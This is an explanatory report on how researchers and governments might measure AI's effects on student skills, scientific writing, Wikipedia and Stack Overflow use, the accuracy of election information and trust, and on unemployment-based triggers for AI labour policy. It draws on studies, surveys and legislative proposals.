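*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) shows how such cheating can affect a large data set. The researchers used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points or lines on a graph. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which runs ALEKS.

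In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. In a college placement test, students also began to answer word problems faster when unsupervised, but not when supervised. A general improvement in mathematics would have appeared in both settings.

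The researchers used randomly assigned questions in the placement test to measure what students remembered. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If 60% of answers had been correct at the start, 53% would be correct with a supervisor in the room and 74% without one, so a college that relied on unsupervised tests would think its students were improving.

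The supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error ranges from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. The researchers also infer AI use from the pattern, since they cannot see which students used a chatbot. The comparison will be harder to repeat because AI agents can now operate a web page. If students give agents the graph problems too, the gap between the two types of problem will shrink even as students rely on AI more.

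### What could serve as a regular series

ALEKS records could become a quarterly indicator, but only for students on that platform. As of May 2026, Fan knew of no system that measured how sustained AI use affects unaided ability across a population. Several existing tests could provide part of that measurement.

| Test | How often | Delay | How AI could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA, for 15-year-olds | Every four years from now on | About a year | Little, if schools supervise the test |
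| OECD survey of adult skills | About once a decade | One to two years | Little, if an interviewer is present |
| Licensing examinations | Often once or twice a year | Weeks or months | Hidden devices, especially in tests taken at home |
| Unaided drills at work | As often as the employer chooses | Days | Hidden use of AI; extra effort on test days |

PISA is an international test run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) notes that it was the first round since generative AI became widespread. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and that average mathematics scores fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025.

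AI cannot have caused all of that decline. Students took the 2022 test, which showed a drop the OECD describes as unprecedented, before ChatGPT existed. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that results in some countries have stagnated or declined for well over a decade. The OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) adds that stronger students tend not to use AI, but weaker students may turn to chatbots because they need more help.

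PISA is also slow. K-12 Dive reports that the test has moved from a three-year to a four-year cycle, so the next one is due in 2029 and its results probably in 2030. In May 2027, the OECD will publish the full results of a new assessment of how students learn with digital tools.

The OECD's survey of adults last collected data in 2022 and 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long, so it is useful as a baseline but poorly suited to early warning.

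Licensing examinations are more frequent, but most professionals take them only once, at the start of their careers. They can reveal poor training but not the later deskilling of an experienced doctor. Average scores among those who pass could also stay level while more candidates fail. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found signs of such selection among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Among most users, those whose practice records suggested reliance on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI. An indicator should therefore include everyone who takes the examination, and ideally those who drop out before it.

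Drills can test experienced staff. Airlines commonly bring pilots back to a simulator every six to twelve months. The US aviation regulator issued a safety alert on manual flying because of concern about reliance on autopilot. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule practice with the AI off and record performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

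A single hospital would struggle to detect a small loss. It would need roughly 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, and about 3,400 for a fall to 25%. National registries could pool enough cases. Norway's already collects the detection figures that Pedersen and colleagues used. Such a registry could follow unaided skill if it also recorded whether the AI was on, and if doctors regularly worked without it. Patients examined without the AI might lose some of its benefit. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known growths would avoid that, though they may concentrate harder on a test than in ordinary work.

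None of these tests records how people use AI in daily life. Fan proposes recruiting thousands of students who agree to share their chatbot conversations, and testing them without AI at the start, soon after use and later. The tests would include some unfamiliar problems, and teachers who grade the students would not see the data. Such a study could show which habits precede a loss of skill, but it would still need a randomised part to show that the habits caused the loss.

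### Which skills people can afford to lose

Some loss of skill is acceptable in exchange for a better tool. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for polyps can concentrate on viewing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilot. In their view, skill reallocation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading.

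Losing an AI tool does more harm when the work can't wait. A hospital can postpone routine colonoscopies if its software fails for a day, but a pilot still has to land if the autopilot disconnects in bad weather.

A loss of skill is also harmful if the person is supposed to check the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the largest gap between the two groups was in debugging, the skill a programmer needs to find faults in AI-written code. Bastani and colleagues similarly object to comparing chatbots with calculators, because chatbots cover far more kinds of thinking and often give wrong answers. The point about wrong answers has weakened, since current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023.

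Better models do not help when people need one skill to learn another. A student who copies every algebra answer may be unable to follow calculus, even if all the answers were right. At work, junior staff learn judgment partly by doing simple tasks, so a shortage of entry-level jobs could keep people from developing it. Fan points out that societies adapted to earlier technologies by teaching the next generation new skills, which requires people who can still learn them.

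Anyone who designs a skill indicator has to decide which losses would matter before choosing the questions. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. They left out code writing because programmers can easily fix syntax errors by searching the web or asking an AI. A test of long division might show a much larger decline, but that decline would leave hardly anyone worse off.

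## Measures of how well a society produces and shares knowledge

Epistemic health is how well a society produces, checks and shares reliable knowledge. Tests taken without AI can show whether a doctor or a student has lost a skill, but people get most of their knowledge from others, through teaching, news, reference works and conversation. No agency measures epistemic health directly. The best-developed statistic in this area is a count of the scientific papers that AI helped to write.

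### Estimating AI use from excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates chatbot use by counting how much more often certain words appear than earlier years would predict. Authors seldom mention that a chatbot helped them, but chatbots overuse words such as "delves" and "crucial". Statisticians estimate the toll of an epidemic in a similar way. Because many people who die in one never receive a diagnosis, they take deaths from all causes and subtract the number expected from earlier years.

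Researchers calculated what share of each year's biomedical abstracts contained each word, using 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate the expected share for 2024. The share containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so scientists had probably used chatbots on at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

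Many AI-assisted abstracts do not contain "potential", so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts with at least one word from a longer list. The share of abstracts with a word from a list of 291 rare words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and the share with a word from a separate list of ten common words was 13.4 points higher. They averaged the two figures and concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

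Ordinary changes in writing fashion are unlikely to explain why some words exceeded their expected share in 2024. From 2013 to 2019, no word did so by more than one percentage point. Some words did during the pandemic, but nearly all of them described subject matter, such as "respiratory", while almost all the 2024 words were stylistic.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the calculation. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the true share of AI-assisted abstracts must be larger. A third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so a chatbot could add it only to the other 67%:

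minimum share = (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 25%

The researchers then chose groups of words so common in AI-assisted text that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one. This turns the minimum into an estimate of the actual share of AI-assisted papers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

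Much of the fivefold difference between the earlier 13.5% and the 68% comes from the change of method, since the new method gives 31% for 2024. AI use still grew quickly when measured with a constant method. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the original method to engineering abstracts and found 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

The word lists go out of date. In journals from the publisher MDPI, the share of abstracts containing "crucial" fell from 9.9% in 2024 to 7.9% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). Authors may be deleting words that readers now associate with chatbots, or newer models may tend to use different ones. The baseline also gets weaker as the last year in which almost nobody used a chatbot becomes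 more distant. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may also adopt chatbots' vocabulary in their own writing, though they expect this effect to be small.

Even a perfect count of papers written with AI help would measure adoption, not harm. It would treat a Korean doctor who asks a chatbot to correct her English the same as a fraudster who asks it to invent a clinical trial. An estimated 85% of papers from South Korea and 28% of those from the UK used AI in 2025, and help with English probably explains part of that gap.

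A measure of harm would have to examine what papers contain. One candidate is how often they cite works that do not exist. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that such citations have become more common, which suggests that some authors no longer check what a chatbot wrote. Readability would be a poor measure. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes a comparison in which ChatGPT's medical abstracts were easier to read than the originals but worse overall.

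### Visits and editing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia depends on volunteer editors, who usually start as readers. If people get their answers from chatbots, fewer will notice and correct errors, and the articles that chatbots draw on could slowly go out of date. A fall in human visits to Wikipedia might therefore be an early warning sign.

Published figures differ on how far visits have fallen. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reports that yearly page views across the foundation's projects fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025, from 194 billion to 177 billion. But a spreadsheet that the foundation's Movement Insights team maintains shows monthly views rising from 16.0 billion in the year to June 2016 to a peak of 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024. They then fell to 18.0 billion in the year to June 2025, which was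 7% below the peak but still 12% higher than in 2016.

The two series cover different months and probably treat automated traffic differently. Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by bots in 2025. If the foundation's filters misclassified a tenth of them as human, that would add nearly 9 billion views to the human count, or about 5% of Henner's total for the year. An error of that size could hide a real decline in readers. In October 2025, the foundation estimated that human views had fallen by about 8% in a year, a figure Pew repeats.

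How much of the decline is due to AI is a separate question. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, examined AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not start to do so in the European Union until early 2025. The researchers compared about 500,000 articles in English with the same articles in German. Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English versions and 10.8% for the German ones:

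relative fall = 1 − (0.843 ÷ 0.892) ≈ 5.5%

A comparison with French gave 4.8%. About two thirds of the English decline also occurred in German, where readers mostly did not see AI Overviews. Some of that shared decline may be seasonal, since the "before" months ran from December to April and the "after" months from May to December.

The 5% is an average over readers who saw AI Overviews and many who did not, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of visits from search. A two-week experiment with 1,000 users supports the direction of the effect, since AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on search results (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Researchers cannot extend the Wikipedia comparison past 2024 in the same way, because German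 and French readers now get AI Overviews too.

For Wikipedia, the supply of editors matters more than visits, and it began to decline long before chatbots. Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. He worries that fewer people now do the work, and he says AI is speeding up the problem but didn't start it. Lyu and colleagues (2025, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan) found that popular articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost more readers after its launch than other articles did. They found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

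Visits to Wikipedia can fall without fewer people benefiting from it. In a draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that five billion people use its content somewhere, although only about 1.5 billion read it on the site each month. The five billion is a rough guess, equal to 90% of all internet users. If it is roughly right, Wikipedia's knowledge is spreading well, and the danger is that too few people will maintain it. Henner himself writes that the articles have never been better, which is consistent both with quality falling years after the number of new volunteers does and with the site needing fewer new volunteers.

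### Questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions in public on the website Stack Overflow. Two 2024 studies cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, one by Burtch and colleagues and one by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that people asked fewer questions there after ChatGPT appeared.

Programmers who ask a chatbot instead of posting on a public question-and-answer site may only benefit, since the chatbot replies at once. Everyone else may lose out, because solutions found in private chats do not enter the public record. The total number of questions posted is a poor measure of this loss. Suppose programmers post 1,000 questions a month, of which 900 already have an answer on the site and 100 are new. If they take all 900 repeats to chatbots, the total falls by 90%, but the public record loses almost nothing. If they take only 50 of the new questions to chatbots,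 the total falls by just 5%, but the public record loses half of the month's new knowledge. A useful indicator would count questions that nobody had answered before.

Online discussion may also have moved from some websites to others. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people commented more in Reddit communities after AI Overviews became available, perhaps because the overviews often link to Reddit. Anyone who tracked a single website could mistake such a move for an overall decline in discussion.

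### Sameness of wording and ideas

If millions of people write with the same few chatbots, their writing may become more alike. Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023, the style words that chatbots favour were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. By 2025, they were almost equally common everywhere. This convergence could be an improvement, since awkward English no longer marks out researchers who are not native speakers.

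The total vocabulary of science does not seem to be shrinking. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) analysed abstracts from 2014 onwards on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. After 2023, vocabulary grew faster than the earlier trend predicted, and new words entered the list of the most common ones more often. Groups of authors can still come to write alike while the total vocabulary grows. New research topics also bring new terms, so AI may not be responsible for the growth.

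Neither finding shows whether ideas are becoming more uniform, because wording can vary independently of ideas. Laboratories could, for example, describe different discoveries in identical prose. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that worldwide dependence on chatbots could make reasoning more uniform as well as language. Researchers could track the effect on reasoning by giving the same open problem each year to groups with and without AI and counting the distinct solutions each group proposes.

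### Chatbots' answers about elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions that voters type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates were about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

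The test reached a wide audience through NPR, the US public radio network, where McQue (2026) reported the companies' responses in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version.

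An error rate alone does not show how many voters are at risk. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre, 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports. Only 12% had used it or planned to use it to find out how to vote, and that is the figure to combine with the results on voting logistics. If each of these people relied on one answer, then out of every 1,000 adults:

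120 people asking × 0.059 ≈ 7 people with an answer that could mislead them

If chatbots made misleading errors half as often by the next election but three times as many people asked them, they would mislead about 11 people per 1,000 (360 × 0.0295), which is more than before.

The average error rate also depends on how much weight each product gets. Counting ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude equally gives an average of about 23%. If 80% of voters used ChatGPT, 15% Copilot and 5% Claude, about 13% of the answers they received would be wrong. The poll also probably undercounts the people who read AI answers, because two of the seven products, AI Overviews and AI Mode, are part of Google Search, and some people who told the pollsters that they did not use AI may have read answers there.

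To judge whether chatbots' wrong answers harm voters, researchers would also need to know how often voters got wrong information before, from neighbours, old leaflets or neglected local websites. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time may be more accurate than some of these sources. Nobody has established that baseline by testing the other sources with the same questions.

Accurate answers also depend on someone reporting the news. Local and regional outlets accounted for 17% of the citations in Gardner's data, more than the national press. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which premium publishers' visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. If chatbots deprive newspapers of readers and income, the quality of news answers could hold up for years and then fall as newsrooms close, and an audit of today's answers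 would not reveal that risk.

### Why higher trust can be a bad sign

Surveys of trust in news or public institutions are cheap and go back decades, but changes in trust are hard to link to AI. PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026) reports that Americans were more sceptical of government information than a few years earlier. Majorities had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about elections, foreign affairs or the environment. Political conflict alone could explain these findings.

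A deeper problem is that trust is good only when the source deserves it. In an invented example, a country has one reliable news source and one unreliable one, and researchers survey people on whether they trust each.

| | Trust the reliable source | Trust the unreliable source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Later, outcome A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Later, outcome B | 70% | 10% | 40% |

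Average trust rises in outcome A even though people no longer tell the two sources apart, and falls in outcome B even though they have become much better at telling them apart. The difference between the two columns is a better indicator. It starts at 20 points, then falls to zero in outcome A and rises to 60 in outcome B. Calculating it requires an independent measure of which sources are reliable.

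Fluent chatbots could push a country towards outcome A, because users can't tell a wrong voter registration deadline from a right one by how it is worded. Users gave above-average ratings to individual conversations even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A fall in trust in chatbots after news of their mistakes about voting could therefore be a healthy response.

### What epistemic health means

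The candidate measures point in different directions partly because people mean different things by a society that knows things well.

The simplest measure is how many people hold true beliefs, which researchers can test with a quiz. But a quiz can only cover questions whose answers somebody already knows, so a society could score highly even if it had stopped discovering anything.

On a second view, a healthy society needs a variety of ideas and methods because nobody knows which will turn out to be right. Accuracy and variety can conflict. Suppose five members of a council each judge a factual question independently and are right 80% of the time. A majority of them will be right 94% of the time, because the others often outvote one person's mistakes. If all five instead rely on the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the majority is right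 only 90% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. They also lose the disagreement that might have made them check their answers. Variety is not a benefit in itself, since people can hold different beliefs that are all false.

A third view is that people should trust sources in proportion to their reliability, because nobody can check most of what they believe. Someone with no medical knowledge can be in a good position if they know which doctor to ask. The weakness of this view is that the people who rate the sources must be trustworthy too, and in a divided country half the population may reject their ratings.

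The last view is that every society makes mistakes, so the best test is how quickly it finds and fixes them. Henner takes this position when he argues that Wikipedia's real innovation was its process of sourcing, debate and visible revision, rather than its articles. A fall in the number of corrections, like a fall in doctors' overrides of AI advice, could mean that there are fewer errors or that fewer people are noticing them. Timing the repair of known errors avoids this ambiguity. For example, the election researchers could ask Claude about the Michigan deadlines every day and record how long it takes to get them right.

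### Why an index needs contested weights

A government might want to combine such measures into one number, as it does with prices. A price index can weight goods by how much households spend on them, but there are no similarly natural weights for measures of knowledge. In the following invented example, each component has a score from 0 to 100.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of belief | 70 | 78 |
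| Diversity | 60 | 50 |
| Justified trust | 60 | 60 |
| Correction of errors | 70 | 66 |
| **Index with equal weights** | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| **Index with half the weight on accuracy** | 66.7 | 68.3 |

An index of epistemic health that weights its four components equally shows a decline, while one that gives accuracy half the weight and divides the rest among the other three shows an improvement. Both indices use the same data, so a minister could choose whichever suited the government's policy on AI.

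The scores also depend on how many points someone decides a 10% fall in new Wikipedia editors is worth. Statistical methods can derive weights from the way the components move together, but moving with the others does not make a component more important. Publishing the components separately avoids the problem for most purposes. Anyone who combines them into a single number has to justify how much a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. One extra point of accuracy makes up for losing one point of diversity under equal weights, and three points under the second scheme.

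## Policies that start when an indicator crosses a threshold

A trigger is a rule fixed in advance that starts a policy when an indicator crosses a threshold. A government must choose the indicator before anyone knows what the figures will be, so a minister cannot later pick whichever number suits the policy. The United States has used such a rule for unemployment benefits for more than 50 years. In 2026, several politicians and two AI companies proposed new triggers in case AI displaces workers.

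### Two existing rules

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, adds up to 13 weeks in states with high unemployment. A state's extension must start when both of these conditions hold:

- insured unemployment rate ≥ 5%
- insured unemployment rate ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same weeks of the previous two years

The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular state benefits divided by the number of jobs covered by unemployment insurance, averaged over 13 weeks. It is much lower than the ordinary unemployment rate because it leaves out people who never qualified and people whose benefits have run out. In mid-2009, near the worst of the Great Recession, the national insured rate was about 5% and the ordinary rate was about 9.5%.

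States may add a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate. It starts the extension when the three-month average reaches 6.5% and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. Because only some states have adopted it, two states with equal unemployment can treat their workers differently.

In its June policy framework on AI and work, Anthropic (2026) notes that these triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of them. One emergency programme that began in 2008 was renewed several times and ran until the end of 2013 (Congressional Research Service, 2014).

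The comparison with earlier years can also end the extra benefits too soon. In an invented example, a state's insured rate is 3% in normal years, jumps to 5.5% and stays there.

| Year at 5.5% | Average of previous two years | Rate needed (× 1.2, and at least 5%) | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0% | 5.0% | On |
| Second | 4.25% | 5.1% | On |
| Third | 5.5% | 6.6% | Off |

In the third year, unemployment is still high, but that high rate has become the baseline for comparison. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, this rule would stop the extra benefits while people still needed them. A 2025 reform bill would drop the comparison, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025). It would also count people who receive extended benefits in the insured rate. They currently leave the count when they move from regular to extended benefits, which lowers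 the rate that the extension depends on.

The Sahm rule measures how fast unemployment is rising rather than how high it is. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed it in 2019 to start automatic payments to households early in a recession:

rise = latest three-month average of unemployment − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

A rise of 0.50 percentage points or more signals a recession. Applied to past data, the rule would have signalled every US recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start. It crossed the threshold again in July 2024, after monthly rates of 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%:

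(4.0 + 4.1 + 4.3) ÷ 3 − 3.60 = 0.53

But output kept growing for the rest of that year. Sahm had cautioned that the rule might be misleading this time, because part of the rise in unemployment came from more people, many of them immigrants, starting to look for work. If Congress had adopted the payments Sahm proposed, they would have gone out while the economy was growing.

The rule can also miss a slow rise in unemployment, because it compares the current rate only with those of the previous 12 months. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points every year, it would go from 4.5% to 6.5% in five years without ever crossing the threshold.

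The 2025 reform bill, as posted on congress.wiki, combines both approaches. It would start Extended Benefits in a state when that state's unemployment rate reached 5.5%, and in every state when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate had risen by half a percentage point.

### The 2026 proposals

| Proposal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, or above historical peaks | Savings accounts and retraining; then longer benefits; then lasting income support and new taxes |
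| Senator Schatz's plan | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal agencies give priority to jobs |
| Representative Casar's bill | A broader unemployment rate above 5% | A higher tax on AI companies, which pays for public jobs |
| Alex Bores's AI Dividend | "Meaningful" displacement of workers by AI | Direct payments to Americans |
| OpenAI's adaptive safety nets | Not specified | Cash, training and wage insurance |

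Anthropic chose unemployment as its main trigger because the rate is widely understood, regularly measured and directly related to the health of the labour market. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, the share of people in work or looking for it, and labour's share of national income, but it gives no thresholds for these measures.

The tiers are planning scenarios, so a law based on them would have to settle many details. Since 1948, unemployment has reached 10% only in 1982–83, in October 2009, and in the spring and summer of 2020. Anthropic does not say what should happen at 7%, a level that would already mean a serious recession. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933.

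Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. It warns that some measures that address the first could make the second worse by tying people's income more closely to employment. Unemployment could reach 10% in either case, so a government cannot choose the right measures from the rate alone.

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, planned a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response". Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that the bill would require grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers to prioritise the effects of their decisions on employment. Schatz does not appear to have introduced it by early December. Much would depend on the wording, because "exceeds 5.5% for two quarters" could refer to each quarter's average or to each of the six months.

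**Greg Casar's** proposal has gone further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) went to two committees after Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced it on August 6. Large AI companies would pay the higher of two amounts, one based on the market value of the tokens they process (the small units of text or other data that models handle) and the other on their AI sales. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks bills, puts the starting rates at 2% for tokens and 3% for sales. If a company processed tokens worth $10 billion and had AI sales of $8 billion, it would owe $240 million:

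2% × $10 billion = $200 million; 3% × $8 billion = $240 million

These rates apply while an unemployment measure called U-4 is at or below 5%, and a formula raises them when U-4 is higher. U-4 includes the people in the ordinary unemployment count plus discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they won't find one.

In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that the tax would increase if AI began to cause significant job loss. But the tax depends on U-4, which does not record why people are out of work, so it would also increase in a recession caused by a banking crisis. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might include a pandemic but probably not an ordinary recession.

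A booming AI industry that displaced nobody would still pay a lot under the tax, because companies would owe the starting rates even when unemployment was low. This casts doubt on a supporter's claim, quoted in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that the tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job loss prove wrong.

**Alex Bores**, a New York politician, proposed the AI Dividend while running for the US House as a Democrat. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quotes a campaign memo saying payments would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". A tax on AI use, shares in AI companies and changes to the tax code would fund the payments. Meeting the condition requires evidence that AI caused the displacement, which no single employment statistic provides. A workable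 version would need several signals, for example a rise in overall unemployment together with a faster rise among workers in occupations that AI can do.

OpenAI would first make existing programmes work well at scale. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* then suggests extra support that expands when AI-driven disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but doesn't specify the indicators or the levels. The Decoder reported that the support would end once conditions stabilised. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

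### What the companies stand to gain

The threshold affects when AI companies start to pay. Anthropic lists levies on AI use among possible sources of revenue only in its highest tier, which is for unemployment above historical peaks. It says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that tier. Under Casar's bill, AI companies would start paying at 4% unemployment.

Anthropic would also support rules that slow firms' displacement of workers, but only at its second-tier levels, about 10%. It wants such rules to apply to all firms, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. The argument is sound, and it also means no company has to restrain itself until a law exists.

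OpenAI's position constrains the company even less for now, because nobody can calculate when unspecified thresholds would be crossed. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called the company's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

Self-interest does not fully explain the companies' positions. Anthropic says in its framework that it is ready to pay its fair share, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, while admitting that this would not be in his economic interest. But *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that neither company answered when Fortune asked whether it supported the taxes and public-ownership plans now before Congress.

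AI companies hold much of the data that a more specific trigger would need. For example, a tax triggered by how much work people hand to AI would rely on usage records from the companies it taxed. Anthropic accepts that AI companies, itself included, should have to report such data. But without independent audits, a company could reduce its tax by changing how it classified conversations.

### Two invented paths

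Suppose national unemployment rises quickly, with quarterly averages of 4.5%, 5.0%, 5.6% and 6.0%. In a second scenario, employers almost stop hiring recent graduates, but unemployment stays near 4.5%. In both scenarios, U-4, which also counts discouraged workers, is about 0.3 points above the ordinary unemployment rate.

| Rule | Unemployment rises to 6% | Hiring of the young collapses |
|---|---|---|
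| Sahm rule | Crosses at the end of the second quarter | No crossing |
| Casar's higher tax rates | Threshold passed in the second quarter | Starting rates only |
| Schatz's response | Starts after the fourth quarter | Does not start |
| Extended Benefits | Only in states well above the average | Does not start |
| Anthropic's second tier | Not reached | Not reached |

On the first path, Schatz's rule triggers a response six months after the Sahm rule does. The wait filters out brief rises, but someone who lost a job in the second quarter would have used up most or all of their 26 weeks of benefits by the time the response began.

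None of the rules responds on the second path. The US labour force is about 170 million people. If 300,000 more young people were looking for work, unemployment would rise by only 0.18 points:

300,000 ÷ 170,000,000 = 0.18%

A small gain in older people's employment would cancel that out. Many graduates would also stay at university or take jobs that don't need a degree, and neither group counts as unemployed. The payroll data on young workers suggest that something like a milder version of this second path may already be under way.

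A policy could start when young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI falls below a threshold. But in payroll data, that employment began to fall before AI was a likely cause, and the estimates changed when researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations. An official unemployment rate for recent graduates would be harder to dispute, although it would miss graduates who had settled for worse jobs.

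The choice of response matters as much as the choice of indicator. Longer unemployment benefits don't help graduates who haven't worked long enough to qualify. Anthropic proposes monthly payments that would cover people who cannot find a first job after a documented search, which would suit the second path well. But it places these payments in the 10% tier, so those graduates would receive them only in a recession, which might never happen.

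### How often an alarm would be real

Even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if the harm it looks for rarely begins. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any quarter that serious displacement begins. The trigger detects 80% of these cases and goes off by mistake in 5% of other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the averages would be:

| | Displacement begins | It does not | Total |
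|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 16 | 49 | 65 |

16 ÷ 65 ≈ 25%

About one alarm in four would be real. A false alarm would occur roughly every five years, and displacement would begin about once every 12 or 13 years.

Whether three false alarms for each real one is acceptable depends on the policy they trigger. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if acting early on a real one does at least three times as much good as acting on a false one does harm. Longer unemployment benefits could easily meet this condition, since even in a false alarm the money goes to people without work. Restrictions on the use of AI might not, because delaying useful medical software by a year could harm patients whether or not the alarm was real. GovAI describes the same tradeoff between wasting resources on an overreaction and leaving workers without support.

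A second signal can reduce false alarms. Suppose the policy starts only if two independent indicators, each as accurate as the first, cross their thresholds in the same quarter. The chance of detection falls to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), but the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). About five alarms in six would then be real:

12.8 ÷ (12.8 + 2.45) ≈ 84%

Real indicators would do less well because they are not independent. A recession unrelated to AI can raise total unemployment and cut graduate hiring at the same time. Comparing AI-exposed occupations with others would give a more useful second signal, since a general recession should affect both.

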